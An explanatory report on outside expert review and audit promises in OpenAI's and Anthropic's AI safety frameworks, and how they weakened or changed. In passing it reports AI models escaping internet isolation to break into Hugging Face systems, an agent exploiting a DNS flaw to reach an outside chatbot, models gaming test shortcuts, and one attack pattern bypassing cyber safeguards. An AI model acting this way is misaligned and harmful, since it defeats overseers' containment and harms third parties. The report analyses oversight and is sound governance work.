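# Promises of outside expert review and independent auditing in AI developers' safety frameworks

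## What does outside review of a safety framework mean?

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company sets out how it will test its models for severe risks, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or help with building biological weapons, and what it will do about the risks it finds. Most companies that publish one are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The first frameworks appeared in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined them later. The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models and reviews developers' risk assessments, keeps a comparison of the published frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

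Developers write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. Outside review is any check on that work by people who do not work for the developer. The case for it rests on the fact that the staff who carry out a framework know far more about whether the company follows it than customers, governments or rival firms do, and often more than the company's own board (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*). Many developers have therefore promised some kind of outside review, but the promises differ greatly in what they would require.

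### From a test to a decision

Most frameworks follow roughly the same sequence. The company tests a model for a dangerous ability and compares the result with a capability threshold, the level at which the ability calls for stronger safeguards or further review. If the model has reached the threshold, the company adds safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of the model. It then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, divides this sequence into an assessment of capabilities and, for models over a threshold, an assessment of whether the safeguards work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

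In biology, for example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice, someone with only basic technical training, to create a known biological or chemical threat. A company might test for this by having biologists grade the model's advice on laboratory work, or by comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine. If the model reaches the threshold, OpenAI's policy requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release. These could include training the model to refuse, filters that block dangerous answers, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Company staff have a lot of room to judge what counts as "meaningfully" and "sufficiently". METR found conditions for holding back a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development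 in eight.

### What an outsider can check

An outsider can check the test results, the safeguards, the company's argument about risk, whether the company follows its own procedures, or the framework itself, and each check requires different evidence.

With test results, the outsider may rerun the company's tests, examine whether they measure the right thing, or bring tests of their own. Each of these produces a finding about one model under one set-up, and a different set-up can change the result considerably. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives two examples. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the raw results suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. In cyber tests by the UK's AI Security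 Institute (UK AISI), a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process during an attempt raised performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the highest limit tried. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak, or only that the tester did too little to draw out its abilities.

Outside reviewers test safeguards by trying to get around them. Finding a way around them is much more informative than failing to find one. UK AISI's testers found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden cyber content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, which proved that the safeguards in that configuration could be bypassed. If the testers had found nothing, a more skilled or more patient attacker might still have succeeded. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release.

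In pre-release testing, outside evaluators or a government institute test a model before the developer releases it, while the developer can still fix what they find. These tests don't certify that a model is safe in general. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes independent tests as a snapshot and says the science is too new for certification. A good result also doesn't show that the company followed its framework. For example, an outside laboratory might correctly find that a model gives novices no useful help with pathogens. The laboratory would still have no way of knowing whether the company had skipped a test that its framework required, run it months after staff began using the model internally, or never shown the result to the committee that was supposed to decide.

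Outsiders can also review a company's risk assessment, judging the evidence and reasoning that connect test results to a decision. They look for unstated assumptions, selective use of data, and places where the company has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 in this way. Sabotage risk here means the risk that the model would covertly undermine the people relying on it. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the report along with other material. Such a review can expose a conclusion that the evidence does not support, which a test of the model alone might never do. But the reviewer starts from the developer's account, and documents describe how safeguards ought to work, which may differ from how they work under attack. METR has also tried a more demanding approach, in which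 the outsider writes the assessment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier engagements.

In a compliance review, outsiders check whether the company followed the procedures in its framework. They rely mostly on internal reports, records of decisions and interviews with staff, and sometimes examine the technical systems themselves. Reviewers can establish that a required test took place on time, or that the right person signed off on a release. If the framework contains only loose commitments, almost any conduct complies with it, and Homewood and colleagues warn that the review can then become box-ticking. They also expect some employees to withhold information from reviewers, out of fear of retaliation or because bad news might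 delay a launch that everyone stands to gain from.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance review from adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework's thresholds are in the right place and whether its prescribed safeguards would be enough. The two reviews can reach opposite results because a company may violate a strong framework or comply fully with a weak one.

### What makes a review an independent audit

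An independent audit is a check against stated criteria by a body that the company does not control and that has access to non-public evidence. It can cover any of the five objects above if there are criteria to judge them by, but suitable criteria are hard to find. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI-specific risk management standards predate frontier models and address narrower systems. An auditor can use the company's own framework instead, but those criteria will be as vague as the framework.

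People in the field use the word "audit" inconsistently. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" for checks against a company's own voluntary rules, because "audit" usually implies a more formal process and a higher level of assurance. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist in December 2025, but they count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Readers can therefore infer little from a company's use of the word "audit" unless they know the criteria, the auditor's access and the auditor's independence.

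Even a proper audit can mislead. Brundage and colleagues describe an "abstraction error", which means mistaking a sound finding about one part for a finding about the whole. An auditor might correctly conclude that a company's flagship chatbot is well protected while a riskier model runs inside the company with fewer restrictions, or the company might change a filter the week after the audit ends. They also borrow the idea of an "expectations gap" from accounting, where the public tends to think that a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors have a more modest task. At the two lower levels of assurance in their scheme, auditors may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception.

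### Who the outsiders are

Consulted experts are the least independent kind of outsider. They supply knowledge that the company lacks, but the company frames the question and draws the conclusion. For example, a company might ask a virologist to try a model and fill in a survey about how useful it was. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes panels of experts who scored how much ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 could each help a novice in biology.

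Contracted evaluators, such as METR or Apollo Research, design and run their own tests and often publish under their own names, but they depend on the developer for access. OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors regardless of their findings, and some decline the money. Contract excerpts published by OpenAI also require assessors to get its written approval before publishing research drawn from the work. OpenAI describes this as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

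Government institutes have knowledge that private testers cannot easily get, especially about national security threats. The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions is a good way to find out what a model can do, but it reveals little about how well the public version resists misuse.

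Audit firms, including the large accounting firms, know how to check whether an organisation did what it said it would do. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms high on compliance work and low on AI expertise, and specialist evaluators low on compliance work and high on AI expertise. One organisation can also do several jobs. METR tests models, reviews companies' reports and writes its own assessments, so readers can't tell from its name alone in a company's announcement which kind of review took place.

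### Six questions for reading a promise

Homewood and colleagues organise their guidance on compliance reviews around six practical questions. With some changes, a similar set works for any promise of outside review:

1. Who reviews? A firm with no other business with the company is in a different position from an adviser of the company's choosing.
2. What do they review? The answer should name one or more of the five objects. "Our safety work" could mean any of them.
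3. What access do they get? Some testers can only send a model questions and read its answers; others see its internal reasoning, its weights, company records or staff. Companies have grounds for caution. An insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later exploited it to reach Capital One's banking data.
4. What triggers the review? It may be a date, an event such as a release, or the company's own sense that the time is right.
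5. Who publishes the findings? The reviewer might publish in full, the company might issue a summary, or the public might learn only that a review happened.
6. What follows from a bad finding? The company might have to delay a release until it fixes the problem, or it might have no obligation at all.

The strength of a promise of outside review depends heavily on its verb. A hypothetical framework could complete a sentence beginning "Before we release a model that crosses a capability threshold" in three ways. The strongest is "our safeguards will be audited by an independent firm". A weaker version is "we will solicit input from outside experts on our safeguards". The weakest is "we may consult outside experts on our safeguards where appropriate".

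| Question | "Will be audited by" | "Will solicit input from" | "May consult where appropriate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | An independent firm | Experts of the company's choosing | Possibly nobody |
| What do they review? | The safeguards, against some set of criteria | Whatever the company asks about the safeguards | Whatever the company asks, if it asks |
| What access do they get? | Unstated, though an audit implies non-public evidence | Unstated; a short briefing would do | Unstated |
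| What triggers the review? | Every release of a model over a threshold | Every release of a model over a threshold | The company's view that consultation is appropriate |
| Who publishes the findings? | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| What follows from a bad finding? | Unstated; the company could release anyway | Nothing; the company need only have asked | Nothing |

A release without an audit would break the audit version of the promise, but this version is still weaker than it sounds. It doesn't require anyone to publish anything, so the public might never learn whether the audit took place. The company could also keep this promise while ignoring the testing schedule elsewhere in its framework. It could probably satisfy the middle version by emailing two professors in the week before launch.

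The weakest promise of outside review is a discretionary clause, which applies only if the company decides it should, so the company cannot break it. Such clauses usually contain words like "may", "as appropriate" or "where feasible". Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing them with stated conditions that would oblige the company to consult someone. Frameworks often contain both strong and weak promises. In 2025, Anthropic's included a commitment to commission compliance reviews and a clause under which it "may" seek expert input before final decisions. A company can also do more or less than its framework says, for example by commissioning a thorough review when it promised only that it may consult experts, or by failing to hold an audit it promised.

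## What did OpenAI promise about independent audits, and what does it promise now?

In December 2023 OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its tests for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it built in response. In April 2025 it removed that promise without saying so. Most of the clauses that replaced it apply only if OpenAI decides a release needs outside scrutiny. Since then OpenAI has published a second framework aimed at regulators, brought outside assessors into its offices and begun to rewrite its safety rules, but it has not restored the promise.

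### The audit clause of December 2023

The promise appeared in OpenAI's first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The framework centred on a scorecard, on which OpenAI would rate its models from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would rate each model both with and without safeguards. It would release only models that scored "medium" or lower with safeguards, and would continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower.

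OpenAI's own staff would produce these ratings, so a careless or generous rating could put a dangerous model on the market. To address this, OpenAI wrote that the scorecard tests and the matching safeguards "will be audited by qualified, independent third-parties to ensure accurate reporting of results". Auditors could either reproduce the findings or review the methodology.

OpenAI could have satisfied the clause with either method, but the two can catch very different problems. One sample test in the beta measures how much better people do in a hacking contest when they have ChatGPT. To reproduce the result, an auditor would have to run the contest again with new contestants. To review the methodology, the auditor might only read the protocol and ask whether the contestants were skilled enough, or had enough time with the model, for the result to be meaningful. Reading the protocol takes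 much less work, but it wouldn't reveal that staff had recorded the scores wrongly.

The clause was much weaker on timing. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, would set how often audits happened, and the leadership or the board could also request them. Decisions about audits would follow the company's usual process, in which the group's chair makes a recommendation, the leadership decides and the board can overrule. The people whose judgement the audits would test therefore also controlled when they took place. OpenAI set no minimum frequency for audits, although in the same list it recommended at least one safety drill a year. An outsider could hardly have named a date by which OpenAI was in breach, though never holding an audit would still have broken the promise, because the clause used the word "will".

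OpenAI also assigned staff to third-party auditing. The Preparedness team, which ran the tests, was to coordinate with the Trustworthy AI team on it. This is a small sign that OpenAI expected to carry out the audits when it wrote the clause.

Two worked examples at the end of the beta show where an audit would fit. In one, a newly trained model scores "high" on persuasion, and OpenAI adds safeguards that lower the rating to "medium". A third-party audit then confirms the lower rating before the company approves the release. In the other, staff discover a better prompting technique and forecast that a model still in training will reach "critical" in cybersecurity within six months. The audit takes place before OpenAI does the further development that would bring the model to that level. In both examples, the audit comes early enough for a bad result to change the decision. But both add a condition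 that is not in the clause itself, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

The public might have learned little from these audits. OpenAI promised to make audit records visible to its board and, with redactions, to its staff. It did not promise to publish them, and it did not say what it would do if an auditor disagreed with a rating. The auditors also would not have checked whether OpenAI followed its own procedures.

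Early readers mostly focused on issues other than audits. The blogger Mowshowitz welcomed the label "Beta" in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, and some early critics said that some thresholds looked too high.

### What took its place in April 2025

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. It replaced the scorecard with two internal documents. A Capabilities Report sets out what a model can do, and a Safeguards Report sets out how OpenAI will contain the risk. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leadership on whether to release the model. OpenAI also cut the levels to two, High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion under the framework.

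The new version has separate clauses on outside testing of capabilities, outside testing of safeguards, expert opinion and security audits. The clause on capabilities contains three conditions. OpenAI will work with third parties to evaluate a model independently "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing", and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI could therefore keep this promise without any outside evaluation taking place. If automated tests put a new model just short of the High threshold in biology, for example, the Safety Advisory Group might accept that result or ask OpenAI's own experts for more evidence. Even if the group wanted an outside laboratory to run a study, the company could conclude that no suitable laboratory was free or that a study lasting several weeks was not feasible before launch.

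Outside testing of safeguards again requires OpenAI to "deem" that a release warrants it, and high-quality testing must be available. OpenAI says it "may seek this out in particular" for models over the High threshold, so the testing is optional even for those models.

The most weakly worded clause is the one on expert opinion, under which the Safety Advisory Group "may opt to get independent expert opinion" on the evidence before it. If the group does ask for an opinion, OpenAI promises to include it in the analysis on which the group bases its decision. On that point the clause improves on the beta, which did not promise that auditors' findings would reach the people deciding on a release.

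Only the clause on security audits is close to unconditional. For models at the High level, OpenAI promises to have third-party auditors validate its security controls "regularly" and to publish summaries of security findings from time to time. These audits cover whether a thief or a disloyal employee could get at the company's systems, including the model's weights. They do not cover how dangerous the model is or whether users can get round its refusals. The clause is in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards, which OpenAI warns against reading as a definitive list, although the security part begins "We will require".

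OpenAI probably found it easier to be firm about security because security auditing is an established trade. The company names standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which audit firms already use to check thousands of businesses. Nobody had a comparable standard for judging whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a pathogen.

| Question | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
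| Who reviews? | "Qualified, independent third-parties" | Third parties or experts whom OpenAI chooses; third-party auditors for security |
| What do they review? | Scorecard tests and the matching safeguards | Capabilities, safeguards or the evidence behind a decision; security controls |
| What access do they get? | Unstated, though reproducing a test would require access to the model | Unstated |
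| What triggers the review? | A schedule set by the Safety Advisory Group, or a request from the leadership or board | OpenAI's own judgement ("if we deem", "when available and feasible", "may"); for security, "regularly" once a model is at the High level |
| Who publishes the findings? | Nobody has to; records go to the board and staff | Unstated for models; OpenAI summarises security findings |
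| What follows from a bad finding? | Unstated | Unstated, but any expert opinion goes to the Safety Advisory Group |

The biggest difference is that the 2025 version lets OpenAI decide whether outsiders review a model's capabilities or safeguards. Under the beta, OpenAI would have broken its promise if it had never scheduled or requested an audit. The 2025 version leaves the decision to the company even at the Critical level, which OpenAI reserves for models that could create entirely new routes to severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group "retains discretion" over when to request deeper evaluation of a model that may be near that level.

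The 2025 version also omits a less prominent promise OpenAI made in the beta, to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to models around their release.

OpenAI probably does more than its framework requires. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with external testers. OpenAI also had outsiders review its tests of the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. The relevant clauses in its framework left this work optional, so OpenAI could stop doing it under commercial pressure without changing the framework.

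### No published audit and no explanation

The audit clause was in force for almost sixteen months. In that time, OpenAI published results under the framework for at least six releases: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). No independent audit of these results appears to have been made public. In February 2025, shortly before an AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) reported its progress on its voluntary commitments. The report's opening summary credits internal processes, external collaborations and transparent reporting, but does not mention audits.

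It is more likely that no audit took place than that OpenAI kept one confidential. A confidential audit is possible, since OpenAI had promised to show the records only to its board and staff. But a company with a clean audit would have had good reason to mention it, at the latest when it dropped the clause.

OpenAI does not appear to have explained the change either. The 2025 version includes a change log with twelve entries, one of which says that OpenAI "deprioritized" safety drills in favour of continuous attempts to break its own safeguards. The beta had included safety drills, the audits and the promise of outside access in a short list of accountability measures. The log omits the other two. It covers only "key changes", so the omission does not make it false, but a reader who relied on it would not have learned that the audit promise was gone. The announcement of the new version, which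 describes the changes as "targeted improvements", does not mention the removal either.

The change may have innocent explanations. The scorecard no longer existed under that name, so a clause about auditing it needed rewriting anyway. OpenAI had also stopped measuring safeguards by repeating the capability tests with the safeguards switched on. It now calls that approach "flawed", and paying auditors to confirm the results would have made little sense. But OpenAI could have applied the promise to the new Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports by changing a few words.

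Speed may also have mattered. OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that it now releases models more often and needs automated tests that can keep up. An audit before every release would have been a burden, but the beta never required that, and the Safety Advisory Group could have chosen one audit a year.

The best explanation may be that OpenAI could not find qualified auditors, as it hinted in 2023. Brundage and colleagues thought that proper frontier AI auditing still did not exist at the end of 2025. If that was the reason, OpenAI could have said so and kept the promise with the proviso, as in the beta's two examples. OpenAI doesn't seem to oppose auditing in principle, since it has announced support for California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

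### The framework for regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, which is still in force and which OpenAI (2026) said "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

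The new framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework. The risks it covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework is about the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new framework's language on external experts is also weaker. Its only paragraph on them begins "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains". OpenAI then says this input could include independent evaluators, stress tests of safeguards for models near a new risk tier, and expert opinions for the Safety Advisory Group.

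These are the same activities as in the 2025 Preparedness Framework, but the verb is weaker. Under the 2025 text, which OpenAI wrote voluntarily, the company "will" work with outside testers once it has decided that a release warrants outside testing and has found suitable ones. Under the paragraph written for regulators, which is in a document OpenAI wrote to satisfy the law, the company could decide that outside testing was badly needed, find a willing tester, and still do nothing. The older wording continues to apply alongside the new.

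Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI says it takes in feedback from academics and independent experts "where appropriate" when it identifies risks. It also consults outside experts for its risk assessments and considers third-party evaluations when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. These passages describe sources of evidence and do not oblige OpenAI to commission any particular review. When the company accepts the remaining risk of a model, it records a justification informed by its Safety Advisory Group and by external experts "as available and appropriate". It also continues to undergo outside security audits, including a type of SOC 2 audit that checks whether controls worked over a period of months.

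OpenAI also promises to assess, at least once every 12 months, whether the framework is adequate and, for the purposes of the European code, whether the company has followed it. If OpenAI finds that it has not followed the framework, it will draw up a plan to correct this. OpenAI carries out both reviews itself, and its legal department decides which factors to consider.

One clear improvement in the new document is OpenAI's promise to publish a change log, with its reasons, within 30 days of any material update. If a similar rule had applied to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI would probably have had to explain why it had dropped the audits.

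### Astra and the unfinished rewrite

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, one of OpenAI's research models got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced new precautions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that these would include a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company also postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, while it worked on the safeguards and the new framework.

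In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so in any area. Astra had prompted much of the concern, but the announcement still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor by early December 2026.

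Astra's case closely resembles the second worked example in the beta. In both, OpenAI forecast that a coming model would reach "critical" in cybersecurity, paused, and added safeguards. In the example, a third-party audit then had to confirm that the safeguards were good enough before the company went further. The framework in force for Astra required stronger safeguards but no audit of them, so OpenAI could bring in outsiders or rely on its own assessment.

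### Safety cases and the reviews between stages

OpenAI had yet to rewrite the framework, but it described new procedures in separate publications. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about a system's risks, backed by evidence, of the kind already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. It said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

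A safety case is easier to review than a collection of test results because the author has to state each claim and the evidence for it. An outsider can then challenge a specific point in the argument, for example by showing that a monitoring system misses a kind of behaviour the author assumes it will catch. In nuclear power, the operator typically has to satisfy a regulator with its case, whereas OpenAI wrote its own guidelines and, for now, also judges whether its documents meet them.

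OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out a wider system of reviews. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, in which it trains and tests the model in isolation; internal deployment, in which staff use it for everyday work; and external deployment, in which customers get it. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The reviews cover both the model and its safeguards, according to a detailed summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI is prepared to stop training or withhold a release. It has not attached such a definite consequence to any of its promises of outside review.

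Outsiders have a stated role only near the end of this process, when OpenAI has third parties test its most capable models before public release. 日本時事新聞 reports this as something the company does, without the "if we deem" of the 2025 framework, although OpenAI presumably decides which models count as the most capable. The third parties do not approve the release or, as far as the summary shows, review the safety case. Inside the company, the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

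The earlier reviews depend more on trust in the company. When a model moves from research to internal deployment, it can access the internet, the staff's Slack messages, OpenAI's source code and parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in the level of danger. Before the move, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past work by its coding assistant to see how the new model would behave. No outsider has a stated part in judging whether the model passes these tests.

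An incident in September shows what a reviewer of the research stage would have to examine. On 20 September an AI agent in training found a flaw in the set-up of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An outside tester who received the finished model just before release would have learned nothing about the faulty settings or the slow response, because finding them would have required access to the training systems.

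OpenAI began to give a few outsiders some of that access in November 2026. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, to place assessors inside OpenAI. The initial work concerns models during training and internal use, the two stages at which outsiders otherwise have no stated role. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of these assessments as "complementing" its safety cases. The published terms do not require OpenAI to wait for the assessors' findings before it moves a model to the next stage, even though an assessor might well discover that a claim in a safety case is wrong.

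Critics quickly compared the programme with a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz thought the assessors were well chosen and their work valuable, but agreed that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

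One of the four projects comes close to what OpenAI promised in 2023. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how staff from Transluce, a research organisation, will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and report to both OpenAI and the public. This is very similar to "reviewing methodology to ensure soundness", one of the two kinds of audit in the beta. However, the pilot covers different tests from the beta, whose auditors would have checked the ratings that decided whether OpenAI could release a model, including those for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The pilot lasts six weeks, and the Preparedness Framework does not oblige OpenAI to repeat it.

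## How has Anthropic's promise of outside review changed since 2023?

Anthropic has changed its promises of outside review several times since 2023, weakening some and strengthening others. The first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), mentioned outside audits only for models far more capable than any it had. In 2024 Anthropic promised to ask experts for input and to commission a roughly annual check on whether it had followed the policy. In 2026 it set out a detailed procedure for outside review of its risk assessments, but required the review only under narrow conditions. Two months later it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from its board, the power to require an outside review.

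As of early December 2026, neither the conditions nor the Trust appears to have required a review, but METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk assessments by agreement with the company. There is no public evidence that the annual check has taken place.

### Audits for a level that did not exist yet

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Under its core if-then commitments, a model that reached a capability threshold needed a stricter set of safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what safeguards such models would need.

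In its early thoughts on ASL-4, Anthropic wrote that outside audits should help to verify its measures at that level, given how much harm a company with such models could do to others. This promise was for the future, while OpenAI's audit clause of the same year applied to tests OpenAI was already running. Anthropic restructured the policy before it reached the higher levels, so the promise never took effect.

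An auditor could have checked the rest of version 1.0 fairly easily because it set numerical requirements. Anthropic had to repeat its tests at least every three months, use 1% of a model's training compute to draw out the model's abilities, and leave a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic checked its own record against these rules in October 2024 and found four shortfalls, which it still lists on its web page of changes to the RSP (Anthropic 2026). It had finished its most recent tests three days late. It had replaced a placeholder test of autonomy without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage may have required an update. Some tests did not use basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Staff had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin.

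Anthropic judged that none of the four shortfalls had posed more than minimal risk, which is plausible, and few companies publish a list of their shortfalls. But it dealt with three of the four at least partly by changing the policy. For example, after missing a three-month deadline by three days, it extended the interval to six months. The two lessons it drew were that its policies needed more flexibility and that it had to get better at tracking compliance.

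### Input from experts

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. It required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, instead of running tests specified in advance. Anthropic would set out this case in a Capability Report and cover safeguards in a separate report. The company argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. It also replaced the 1% rule and the sixfold margin with general requirements, such as matching the effort it would expect from a real adversary.

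These changes made outside judgement more valuable. Anyone with access to the records can check whether a company ran a test within three months, but a reviewer deciding whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold has to understand the evidence and be willing to disagree with the people who collected it.

Anthropic promised to "solicit input from external experts" while assessing capabilities and safeguards, and said it "may" also do so before its final decisions. Consultation during the assessments was required, which went further than the earlier policy of putting off outside scrutiny until ASL-4, but Anthropic could still choose the experts and disregard their answers.

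In version 2.0, Anthropic also promised a third-party compliance review roughly once a year. Neither clause seems to have changed in the two revisions of 2025, and both were still in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its RSP with version 3.0. Earlier versions had implied that the company would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep risks acceptable. The new version removed that implication and turned many of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

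Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced it. First, capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than the company expected. In biology, its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had appeared by the time those results came in. Second, governments had been slow to act on AI safety. Third, no single company could put in place some of the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

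All this stemmed from a collective action problem. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace of AI development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

That is a serious argument about pausing, but it has little bearing on outside review. Showing a risk assessment to an independent expert takes some staff time and risks a leak, but it doesn't put a company months behind its rivals. The ambiguity of the tests even strengthens the case for review, because a second opinion is more useful when a conclusion rests on judgement than when it rests on a clear measurement. Anthropic gave a separate reason for the limits on outside review, which was that no established organisations or procedures existed for it.

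Williams and Freund, writing for the governance research institute GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, did not think this entirely excused the company. They suggested that Anthropic could commit to working with review organisations, which would encourage people to set them up. Though rather negative about the rewrite at first, they became more positive, mainly because they valued the extra transparency and preferred an honest policy to one that the company would not follow. They remained critical of how review would work, writing that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework" for the time being, because it still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

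Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a far more ambitious form of outside review, but only among its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers, decide which of them must argue for the safety of their systems, and judge whether the arguments are good enough. Until such a system exists, it says, auditors or standards bodies might do something similar on a voluntary basis.

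### When a review is compulsory

Anthropic's own commitment concerns a new kind of document, the Risk Report, which it has promised to publish every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models and some that only staff can use. It describes the models' capabilities and safeguards, assesses the overall risk, and explains why Anthropic believes the benefits justify that risk.

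Anthropic says it will "work toward a practice" of having its Risk Reports reviewed. It is obliged to commission a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Both terms have special definitions, and the definition of "highly capable" is very demanding.

In version 3.0, a model counted as highly capable if Anthropic determined that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers were unsure whether this meant doubling researchers' output or doubling the speed at which AI improves. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, on 2 April, that it meant doubling the speed.

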